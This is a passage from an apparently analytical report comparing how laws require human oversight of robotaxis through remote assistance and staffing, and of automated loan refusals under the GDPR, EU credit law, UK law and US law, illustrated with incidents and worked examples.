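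This gap matters because a maker may rely on remote staff to meet the requirements. Britain proposed guidance that would let a system use remote intervention to follow a police officer's instructions, such as to pull over or avoid a road. An approval authority could then accept a vehicle partly because remote staff will help it, even though no common UN rules cover their training or workload. Countries that want such rules must write their own for now. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

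### A District of Columbia bill and the federal question

A bill before the District of Columbia council would regulate remote staff more closely than California does. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the version of 9 November 2026. The bill would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. The bill itself contains no ratio, so the department could adjust the number as the technology changes.

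The bill would also make the company that runs a robotaxi its legal driver. It would limit each company to 200 vehicles in the District and all companies together to 800. Rogers expects no paid service before 2028 even if the council passes the bill this year, because the District must first fund it, the US Congress must have time to review it and companies must complete local testing.

Congress could also limit what states and cities may require. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would restrict separate state rules on automated driving systems and require manufacturers to prepare safety cases. For almost a decade, NHTSA has encouraged but not required companies to submit safety assessments, although it does require crash reports and compliance with federal vehicle standards. The law firm Covington warns that federal law may already override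 some of California's vehicle equipment requirements, such as the light that shows when the automated system is on. The firm adds that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate California's new rules, and that the state's Teamsters union has vowed to sue.

A federal law on how vehicles are built and perform would not necessarily prevent a city from regulating the people in a control room. But it is hard to separate regulating the vehicle from regulating those people if the manufacturer's safety case includes them in the system that keeps the vehicle safe.

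### How many vehicles should one person support?

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidance that allows driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff in designated areas, with the city government's consent, but requires at least one person for every three vehicles. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, stops a company from cutting staff to save money, and provides spare capacity if many vehicles need help at the same time.

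An assistant's workload depends on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each request takes. Suppose each car asks once every two hours and each response takes 90 seconds. One assistant could then handle forty cars, which would generate 30 minutes of work per hour. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and each car asks every ten minutes, the same fleet generates six hours of work per hour and needs at least six assistants. One assistant for every three cars could handle the power cut, with 27 minutes of work per hour, but would have only about two minutes of work per hour on a normal day. Being idle for so long may make it harder to stay alert.

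The size of the control room matters too. With one assistant for forty cars, about half of the requests on a normal day would arrive while the assistant was busy. If ten assistants shared 400 cars, the same ratio, a standard queueing model predicts that only about 4 per cent of requests would have to wait. A fixed ratio could therefore be too lax for a small company and unnecessarily strict for a large one.

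A limit on response times, like California's 30 seconds for emergency calls, addresses the delay and lets companies decide how to reduce it. But a company may meet the limit for months and then fail on a night when half its fleet stops, and the regulator would see the figures only after the cars had blocked the road. A better rule might require each company to justify its staffing with data on requests for help and to show how it would add staff in a crisis. The regulator could set a minimum staffing ratio for new services and relax it as evidence accumulates. This would require more expertise from the regulator than counting staff, which is a disadvantage for a small city authority.

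### Should remote staff work in the same country?

One argument for domestic staff is that enforcement is easier. British officials will have powers to investigate premises that regulated firms use, but a British search warrant has no force in a control room overseas. It may also be difficult to question or prosecute a remote driver who lives abroad. Local staff are more likely to know the traffic signs and driving customs, and a shorter connection may reduce delays. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres during a 0.3-second delay.

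However, a person's location is a poor measure of competence. A well-trained assistant abroad may know a city's streets better than a new recruit at home, and regulators can test knowledge and connection delays directly. Companies can also spread staff across time zones so that fewer people work at night, when they are more likely to be tired. The cost of domestic staff might lead a company to employ fewer of them. If the law makes a company responsible for its staff, the regulator can punish the company wherever they work.

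The argument for domestic staffing is stronger for remote driving than for remote assistance. A remote driver's mistake or a delayed signal can cause a crash within seconds, while an assistant normally advises a vehicle that can wait safely and check the advice. California gives this difference little weight, since it accepts foreign licences for both jobs.

### The four models compared

The models differ most in how much they depend on a particular person. Germany gives its supervisor specific decisions to make, while Britain leaves the operator to organise the work. The British column includes powers and duties that still depend on regulations.

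| Question | Britain | Germany | Japan | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty? | The self-driving entity for the driving, the licensed operator for the journey | The technical supervisor, alongside the keeper and the maker | The permit holder and its appointed supervisor | The manufacturer, acting through its remote staff |
| What is the task? | Keep the vehicle driving safely and legally; detect and respond to problems | Judge manoeuvres, deactivate the system and contact passengers | Check that the system works, end the operation if it does not, and respond to crashes | Monitor the vehicle and its communication link, assist it and respond to officials |
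| When? | Throughout the vehicle's life for the entity; during each journey for the operator | When the vehicle signals a need or stops for safety | During the operation and after a crash | Whenever the vehicle is driving without a driver; within 30 seconds for emergency calls |
| With what power? | Software updates for the entity; remote help and support vehicles for the operator | Approve or refuse a manoeuvre; deactivate the system | End the operation; send staff to the scene | Advise or immobilise the vehicle; drive it remotely if the company uses remote drivers |
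| What follows from failure? | Compliance orders, fines, or loss of the authorisation or licence | Possible penalties, loss of approval or claims for damages | Suspension or loss of the permit | A notice without a fixed penalty; limits on the fleet; suspension or loss of the permit |

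## What do remote supervisors do, and where has it failed?

Remote staff mainly answer queries that vehicles send when they encounter something unclear. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they organise this work, and all replied. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, gave the most detailed reply.

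### A remote assistance session

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a narrow street and finds a lorry unloading in its lane. The software cannot determine whether the lorry is about to leave, so the car slows or stops and sends a question. At Waymo, an assignment system passes the question to an available agent who is certified for that kind of request. The agent studies the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path round the lorry. The software compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

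The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car. Waymo says that agents respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent responds. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the last passenger left the car clean.

Motional's cars usually stop first and propose a plan to a remote agent, who can approve or replace it. If that fails, the company may send someone to the car. Aurora says its trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if they get no answer.

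In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any one time. Roughly half the agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 included an American team that handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

These agents do not watch the cars. Waymo therefore rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish. The arrangement spares agents hours of watching uneventful traffic but, like Germany's, relies on the vehicle to detect when it needs help.

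### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla's remote staff can do more. They can change a car's path or destination, restart its systems and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it. They can take control only if the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph and its software grants access, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h).

Under the definitions in the previous section, this is remote driving, even if it is rare and slow. Tesla does it so that an employee can move a badly placed car without waiting for a recovery crew or the fire brigade. The drawback is that the car then depends on the connection, although Tesla says the system checks the connection's quality before accepting any commands.

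Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, staff had used this tool only in training.

### What the companies would not disclose

Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Their figures for the delay in sending information between vehicle and staff also varied:

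| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | No figure |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

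This report comes from a senator with a position to defend. The day it came out, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he was preparing a bill on remote staff and had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. He treats overseas staffing as a danger in itself and notes that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate and reserves the most complex emergency work for staff in the United States.

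The companies also defend not disclosing how often remote staff intervene. Waymo calls the frequency of requests a trade secret and argues that the number would mislead, because its cars send requests even when they could proceed confidently. May Mobility says that companies count sessions differently, so their figures would not be comparable. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that its software has become better at getting round such obstacles, but these shares don't show how the total number of sessions has changed.

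Markey overstates the importance of transmission delays. He cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A car that waits for advice and then checks it can tolerate a 300-millisecond delay. The time a car waits for a free agent matters more, and the companies said little about it beyond Waymo's "matter of seconds". Even if the average wait is a few seconds, waits on some days could be very long.

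The refusal to give frequencies is a more serious problem, because a regulator needs them to judge whether a company has enough staff. The safety engineer Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the proper test is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Crash statistics can partly show whether they are on ordinary days, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when an agent is wrong or nobody is free to answer.

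### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, the hinged signs that require traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

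Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Markey asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated images. The agent's location rules out overseas staffing as the cause of this error. A slow connection is unlikely to be the cause, because the median delay to Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds and the car had stood there long enough for four vehicles to pass. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have misread the image, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents partly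 on how long they take to answer each request, which gives them some reason to hurry.

Markey has a stronger case when he doubts the companies' assurance that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. In Austin, the software had referred a factual question to the agent that it could not reliably answer itself. It had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer, and the road ahead was physically clear. The check therefore works better against advice that would cause a collision than against advice that would break a traffic rule, even one that protects children about to cross.

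The car's first response had been correct, and it would have obeyed the law without any help if it had waited until the bus moved off. The remote supervisor replaced this safe decision with an unsafe one, although waiting would have delayed the car by perhaps half a minute.

Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of faults in their software. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted in December, that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the signals ended. It had already updated the software, but most of the violations came after it reported finishing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate. The investigators will need to separate software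 errors from agents' errors, because a software update may not correct a person's mistake.

### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that they could proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the agents answered late.

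Waymo told California's utilities regulator, which licenses its passenger service, that cars in this situation wait until an agent deals with the request. Under Baum and Laux's test, the agents were therefore in the loop at these junctions. Waiting is usually safe for the car's own passengers but less safe for a patient in an ambulance behind it.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Workers had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. These are minimum figures, and SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cautions that the city's records cannot give a complete picture of the effect on emergency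 services.

City staff could not get through to the company either. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, including the call that was on hold for 53 minutes. At 5.46 p.m., the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was stopping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon (Fortune, 2025).

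The same event raised demand for both agents and hotline staff. Cars that got no answer blocked roads, which led to more calls to the hotline. Either service might have coped with an ordinary busy evening.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted the driving software, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it had for each vehicle or when it would have more capacity. Koopman suggested that the company hold mock disaster drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Drills would at least show whether a hotline works before someone needs it. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, concluded more broadly that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, as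 Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported.

### After a collision

An earlier crash in San Francisco showed that stopping and waiting is sometimes the right response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her about six metres. The state's motor vehicle department revoked Cruise's permit to operate without a driver after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and its robotaxi service closed.

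Remote staff can help by finding out where people are before a car moves. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between stationary cars. The car stopped almost at once, and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

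Waymo told Markey that its software is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. This protects a damaged car from the traffic behind it when the connection fails. But after the Cruise crash, a regulator would want to know how the software determines that nobody is under the car.

### How much can seventy people handle?

A rough calculation shows how quickly a queue could build up at Waymo. It uses the company's February 2026 figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents. The request rates and lengths are invented because Waymo does not publish them.

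Suppose that on an ordinary day each vehicle sends one request per hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That makes 25 hours of work per hour. Shared among 70 agents, it takes up about 36 per cent of their time, so hardly any car waits.

Suppose the traffic lights fail and 1,000 cars send a request at once. The junctions are confusing, so each answer takes two minutes. Working in parallel, the agents need about 29 minutes to get through the 2,000 minutes of work. A car in the middle of the queue blocks its lane for about 15 minutes. If only half the agents are certified for such requests, the queue takes 57 minutes to clear.

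Even that is optimistic, because a car that gets through one dark junction soon reaches another. If each car needs help again 20 minutes after its last request was answered, the queue never clears. All 70 agents work without a pause, and each car waits between six and seven minutes every time it requests help.

Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves, and says it will adjust staffing to match. This could make a power cut harder to handle. If the company needs half as many agents on an ordinary day, it may employ only half as many, but the number of cars that meet the same difficulty together in a power cut grows with the fleet. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. For 70 agents to be no busier than in the first example, each of those vehicles could request help only once every six hours and forty minutes.

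### What a duty to detect and respond would require

A licensed operator in Britain has a duty to detect problems and respond to them. A pool of agents who wait for questions would meet only part of that duty, because they respond to problems but rely on the software to detect them, even though they are supposed to catch that software's mistakes.

California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026, after three of the company's cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If a car does not recognise that a road is closed, nothing triggers a request for help, however many agents are free. An operator with a duty to detect problems would need other sources of information, such as notices of roadworks, calls from the police and an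 automatic alarm when a car stays stopped in a traffic lane for more than a minute or two. It would also need somebody to look for patterns, because ten cars stalling in the same district within five minutes probably indicate a problem affecting the whole district.

An operator has to plan its remote support for the evening when the most cars need help. It can reduce the number of requests for help instead of hiring enough agents to answer 1,000 at once. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will withdraw robotaxis from service, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. A company could also program its cars to park before they reach a junction where the traffic lights are out if the wait for an agent becomes too long. Some cars will still get stuck, so the operator needs crews nearby who can move them.

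In Austin, the operator needed a safeguard against an agent who was confident but wrong, and faster answers would not have helped. It could require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything its software suspects is a school bus, or tell the car to keep waiting while its sensors still detect flashing lights. Both measures would add delay and sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily. That seems reasonable where children may be crossing, though it would be excessive for a question about a badly parked van.

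Only the company can take most of these measures. An agent who answers one question and returns to the pool does not decide how many colleagues are on shift, the wording of the software's questions or when to suspend the service. A duty placed on that agent alone would not cover the decisions that caused the trouble in San Francisco.

A regulator that asks a company to justify its staffing with data will learn little from average response times, because a few hours of very long waits barely affect a yearly average. The longest waits, the number of cars waiting at once and the results of drills would be more informative. The companies object to publishing their figures because competitors would read them. That is a reason to give the figures to the regulator in confidence, and both Aurora and Waymo offered Markey's office further discussions.

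## When must a person decide on a loan, or review a refusal?

A robotaxi in difficulty can stop and wait for a remote agent, but an online lender's software usually refuses an applicant before any employee has read the application. Lawmakers can require a person to take part before the refusal or let the applicant ask for a human review afterwards. Some require the lender only to give written reasons.

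Suppose a woman applies online for a loan to buy a used car. She scores 612, and the bank's software refuses everyone below 620. Her score is low partly because the credit bureau still lists a phone bill she paid a year ago as unpaid. Without that mistake she would have scored 631, and the software would have sent her application to an underwriter. Her options for responding to the refusal depend largely on where she lives.

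### The European rule on automated refusals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour.

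In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated the rule as a prohibition, although the wording suggests a right that each person has to invoke. A firm can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains.

There are three exceptions. A bank may let software decide if an automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide similar safeguards. The GDPR therefore doesn't normally require a person to decide on her loan, but if a bank uses an exception to refuse her automatically, a person must be available to intervene afterwards.

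It is less certain whether a bank qualifies. Automation makes lending cheaper and faster, but an underwriter could have judged her application, so it is debatable whether an automated decision was "necessary" for the contract. Consent is also a weak basis, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who must either tick the box or go without the loan has little choice.

A bank can also avoid Article 22 by giving an employee a real part in the decision. Rijo recounts that 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities required this involvement to be more than "a token review". If the employee approves whatever the score indicates, Article 22 still applies.

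### When the score is already the decision

When a bank refuses a loan because of a credit bureau's score, the bank can say that it only followed the score, and the bureau can say that the bank decided. The German credit bureau SCHUFA made the latter argument in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case better known as *SCHUFA*.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to disclose her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018 and lost. She then went to court, and the German judges referred the question to the Court in Luxembourg.

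In December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the lender were treated as making a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score. OQ would then have had a right to an explanation only from the lender, which generally could not explain the score because it did not have the information.

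The judgment puts Article 22's duties on the bureau, which needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores. The bureau has no loan contract with the applicant, so the German judges looked for a national law that authorised scoring. They doubted that the existing provision was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to them.

Article 22 may also apply to the bank, since its own refusal may be a second automated decision. Each firm can solve only part of the applicant's problem. An employee at the bureau can remove the unpaid phone bill and recalculate her score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its underwriter may not know why the score was 612.

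### How much must the bank add?

The Court set no percentage threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German judges' description, in which banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The result could have been different if the finding about the banks had been different.

Suppose 1,000 people with an insufficient score apply to one bank. If the bank refuses 980 of them, it very probably draws strongly on the score. If it lends to 400 of them after checking their income and rent, the score looks more like one consideration among several.

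However, counting refusals can mislead. People with low scores often have low incomes too, so a bank might refuse 980 of them even after reviewing every file carefully. A better test would be to compare applicants with the same low score but different incomes. If the bank refuses the well-paid ones just as often, the score determines the outcome.

Putting an employee between the score and the refusal therefore doesn't change the bureau's position unless the score then has less influence on the decision. This is awkward for the bureau, because its legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. It could ask them, but they may not know or may prefer not to say.

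If a bank builds its own model and uses the bureau's data as one of thirty inputs, the bureau's score may no longer play a determining role. The bank would then be making the automated decision and would have the duties under Article 22.

### An explanation that the applicant can use

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation must contain, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog.

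The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU said in its press release that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The bureau has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

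A good explanation for the applicant with the phone bill could be one sentence stating that she would have scored 631 instead of 612 with no unpaid bill on file. She would then know which entry to dispute and that correcting it would take her past the automatic refusal. The explanation also reveals little about the rest of the model.

A bureau can still claim that some of the information is a trade secret, but it cannot decide that for itself. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects this to burden the authorities and to raise further questions about when and how they should become involved. That seems likely if bureaus routinely claim secrecy, and the answer will probably come too late to help the applicant buy the car she wanted. But courts can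 set short deadlines. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and ordered a credit bureau to provide the required information within four weeks.

### A right to review under the Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply the more specific rule in Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive. It gives consumers a right to human intervention if the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The assessment need not be solely automated, so an applicant has this right even if an underwriter spent half an hour on her file, provided that an automated score also played a part.

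Human intervention has three components. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view, and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. The European Union adds in the preamble that the explanation should include the main variables.

The lender must tell an applicant without delay that it has refused her, that the assessment used automated processing, and how she can obtain a human assessment and contest the decision. If the refusal was based on a credit database, the lender must also tell her, free of charge, which database it consulted, the result, and the kinds of data it took into account. The applicant could use this notice to trace the phone bill without invoking the GDPR.

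She might then send the bank her receipt. The reviewer enters the correction, the score rises to 631, and the application goes to an underwriter, who looks at her income and expenses. The bank may still refuse. The preamble states that a review should not necessarily lead to credit. Article 18 allows a lender to grant a loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet its terms, so a reviewer can correct a mistake or consider new evidence but cannot approve the loan out of sympathy.

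Article 18 also forbids lenders from basing an assessment only on credit history. A bank that refuses people on a credit bureau's record alone would break this rule even if its staff reviewed the refusals well.

The article sets no deadline for the review and does not require a reviewer who had no part in the original refusal. A bank could take six weeks, or return the file to the underwriter who rejected it.

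The directive required EU countries to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. Because a directive binds governments, an applicant generally can't enforce it against a private bank if her country is late, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Her GDPR rights, by contrast, apply directly in every member state. The directive also generally excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000, for which a wrong refusal can do more damage.

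### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a milder second draft, which keeps the prohibition but clarifies in the preamble that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken the argument that a bank doesn't need automation because it could employ underwriters. Applicants would still be entitled to human intervention after a refusal, so the change would mainly help banks justify automating the first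 decision.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final law can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Duball still described the package as a proposal on 23 November (*McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies for now.

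### Britain permits automated decisions with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse an applicant automatically, unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

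A British bank must still tell the applicant about the automated decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In practice, she has much the same remedy after a refusal as an applicant in France. The main difference is that the British bank doesn't have to justify its use of automation.

These safeguards apply if a decision had "no meaningful human involvement". Under the Act, firms must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, which makes it harder for a bank to rely on a quick human check of a score. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Under the old law, the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already advised that reviewers must weigh the machine's recommendation against other facts and have the competence and authority to reject it.

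The position of British credit bureaus is less clear. The *SCHUFA* judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. If they do not follow it, a bank may be able to give an applicant a human reviewer but not an explanation of the bureau's score, which is the problem that concerned the CJEU.

### The United States requires reasons, not a reviewer

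An American applicant has no general federal right to have a person decide on her loan or review a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give her an adverse action notice if it refuses. The lender must normally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. In a refusal, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough.

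Lenders can derive these reasons by comparing her points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed. Suppose she has 19 fewer points than they do for her payment record, 5 fewer for the length of her credit history and 16 more for her low card balances. In total she is 8 points short. Her payment record is the largest shortfall, so the notice will give an overdue account as the main reason. Software can do this calculation and send the notice without an employee's help.

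A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used information from a credit bureau. The notice must then name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The lender remains responsible for the refusal and must be able to give reasons even if it bought the score from someone else. In the EU, by contrast, a bureau whose score determines the outcome may legally count as having made the decision and owe the applicant an explanation.

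The American system serves this applicant fairly well. The notice cites an overdue account, the credit report shows the phone bill, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate her dispute. She can then apply again, though the lender doesn't have to reopen her first application. The system helps less when the data is correct but incomplete. An applicant whose credit record worsened during a long illness has no error to dispute, and no one at the bank is required to hear her explanation.

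In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, proposed to stop treating a lender's neutral rules as discriminatory merely because they have unequal effects. The proposal also covered marketing to borrowers and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it would not give refused applicants a human reviewer.

### State rules and the exemptions for lenders

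Colorado went further in a 2024 AI law covering important decisions in several fields, including lending. It entitled people who received an unfavourable decision to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 while they argued about rewriting it, so the 2024 text may not reflect lenders' present duties.

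That text treated many banks and credit unions as compliant if financial regulators already examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict. The exemption avoided duplicate supervision, but it could also have left a bank's customers without the appeal, because regulators may examine a bank's models thoroughly without hearing from applicants the bank refused.

In California, new rules on automated decisions will apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields that include lending. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. A business must generally let people opt out of the automated process, but it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer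 instead.

These rules will probably do little for someone seeking a car loan. They are part of California's consumer privacy law, which exempts personal information that the federal financial privacy law already covers, as well as much of the data in credit reports. Most of what a bank knows about a borrower is in one of those categories. The federal law concerns finance for personal and household purposes, so a self-employed plumber borrowing to buy a work van might have more protection under the Californian rules than someone borrowing to buy a family car.

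### Two hundred refusals an hour

Now suppose the bank changes its process so that the software puts refusals in a queue instead of sending them, and an employee confirms each one with a click. The employee confirms 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds.

Under Baum and Laux's test, this employee is in the loop, because the refusals would stop if nobody clicked. That shows only where the person stands in the process. Eighteen seconds is enough to read a score and a name, but not to open the bureau's record, notice that the phone bill looks odd and compare it with the applicant's bank statements. The consequences differ from one law to another:

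| Law | Test | Likely result for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did a person play a meaningful part in the decision? | No; the bank needs an exception and must provide safeguards |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Did the assessment involve automated processing? | Yes; the applicant can ask for a review, whatever the employee did |
| British data law | Was there meaningful human involvement? | No; the bank must provide safeguards |
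| California's rules | Did the employee understand the output, consider other information and have authority to change the result? | No; but the rules may not cover the bank's data |
| US federal law | No test of human involvement | The employee makes no difference; the bank must still give reasons |

Whether 18 seconds is long enough depends on what the employee has to decide. It is ample for confirming that an applicant is under 18, if the bank cannot lend to minors, but far too short for judging whether someone will repay a loan, unless other staff have already examined the file.

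A regulator cannot tell from the reversal rate alone whether an employee is reviewing refusals properly. An employee who reverses one refusal in a thousand may be confirming them without reading the files, or may be reading carefully and finding few mistakes because the model is excellent. The bank could test this by secretly adding 50 files with known mistakes to the queue. If the employee confirms 48 of them, the review is not working, but catching most of the mistakes would suggest that the low reversal rate reflects a good model.

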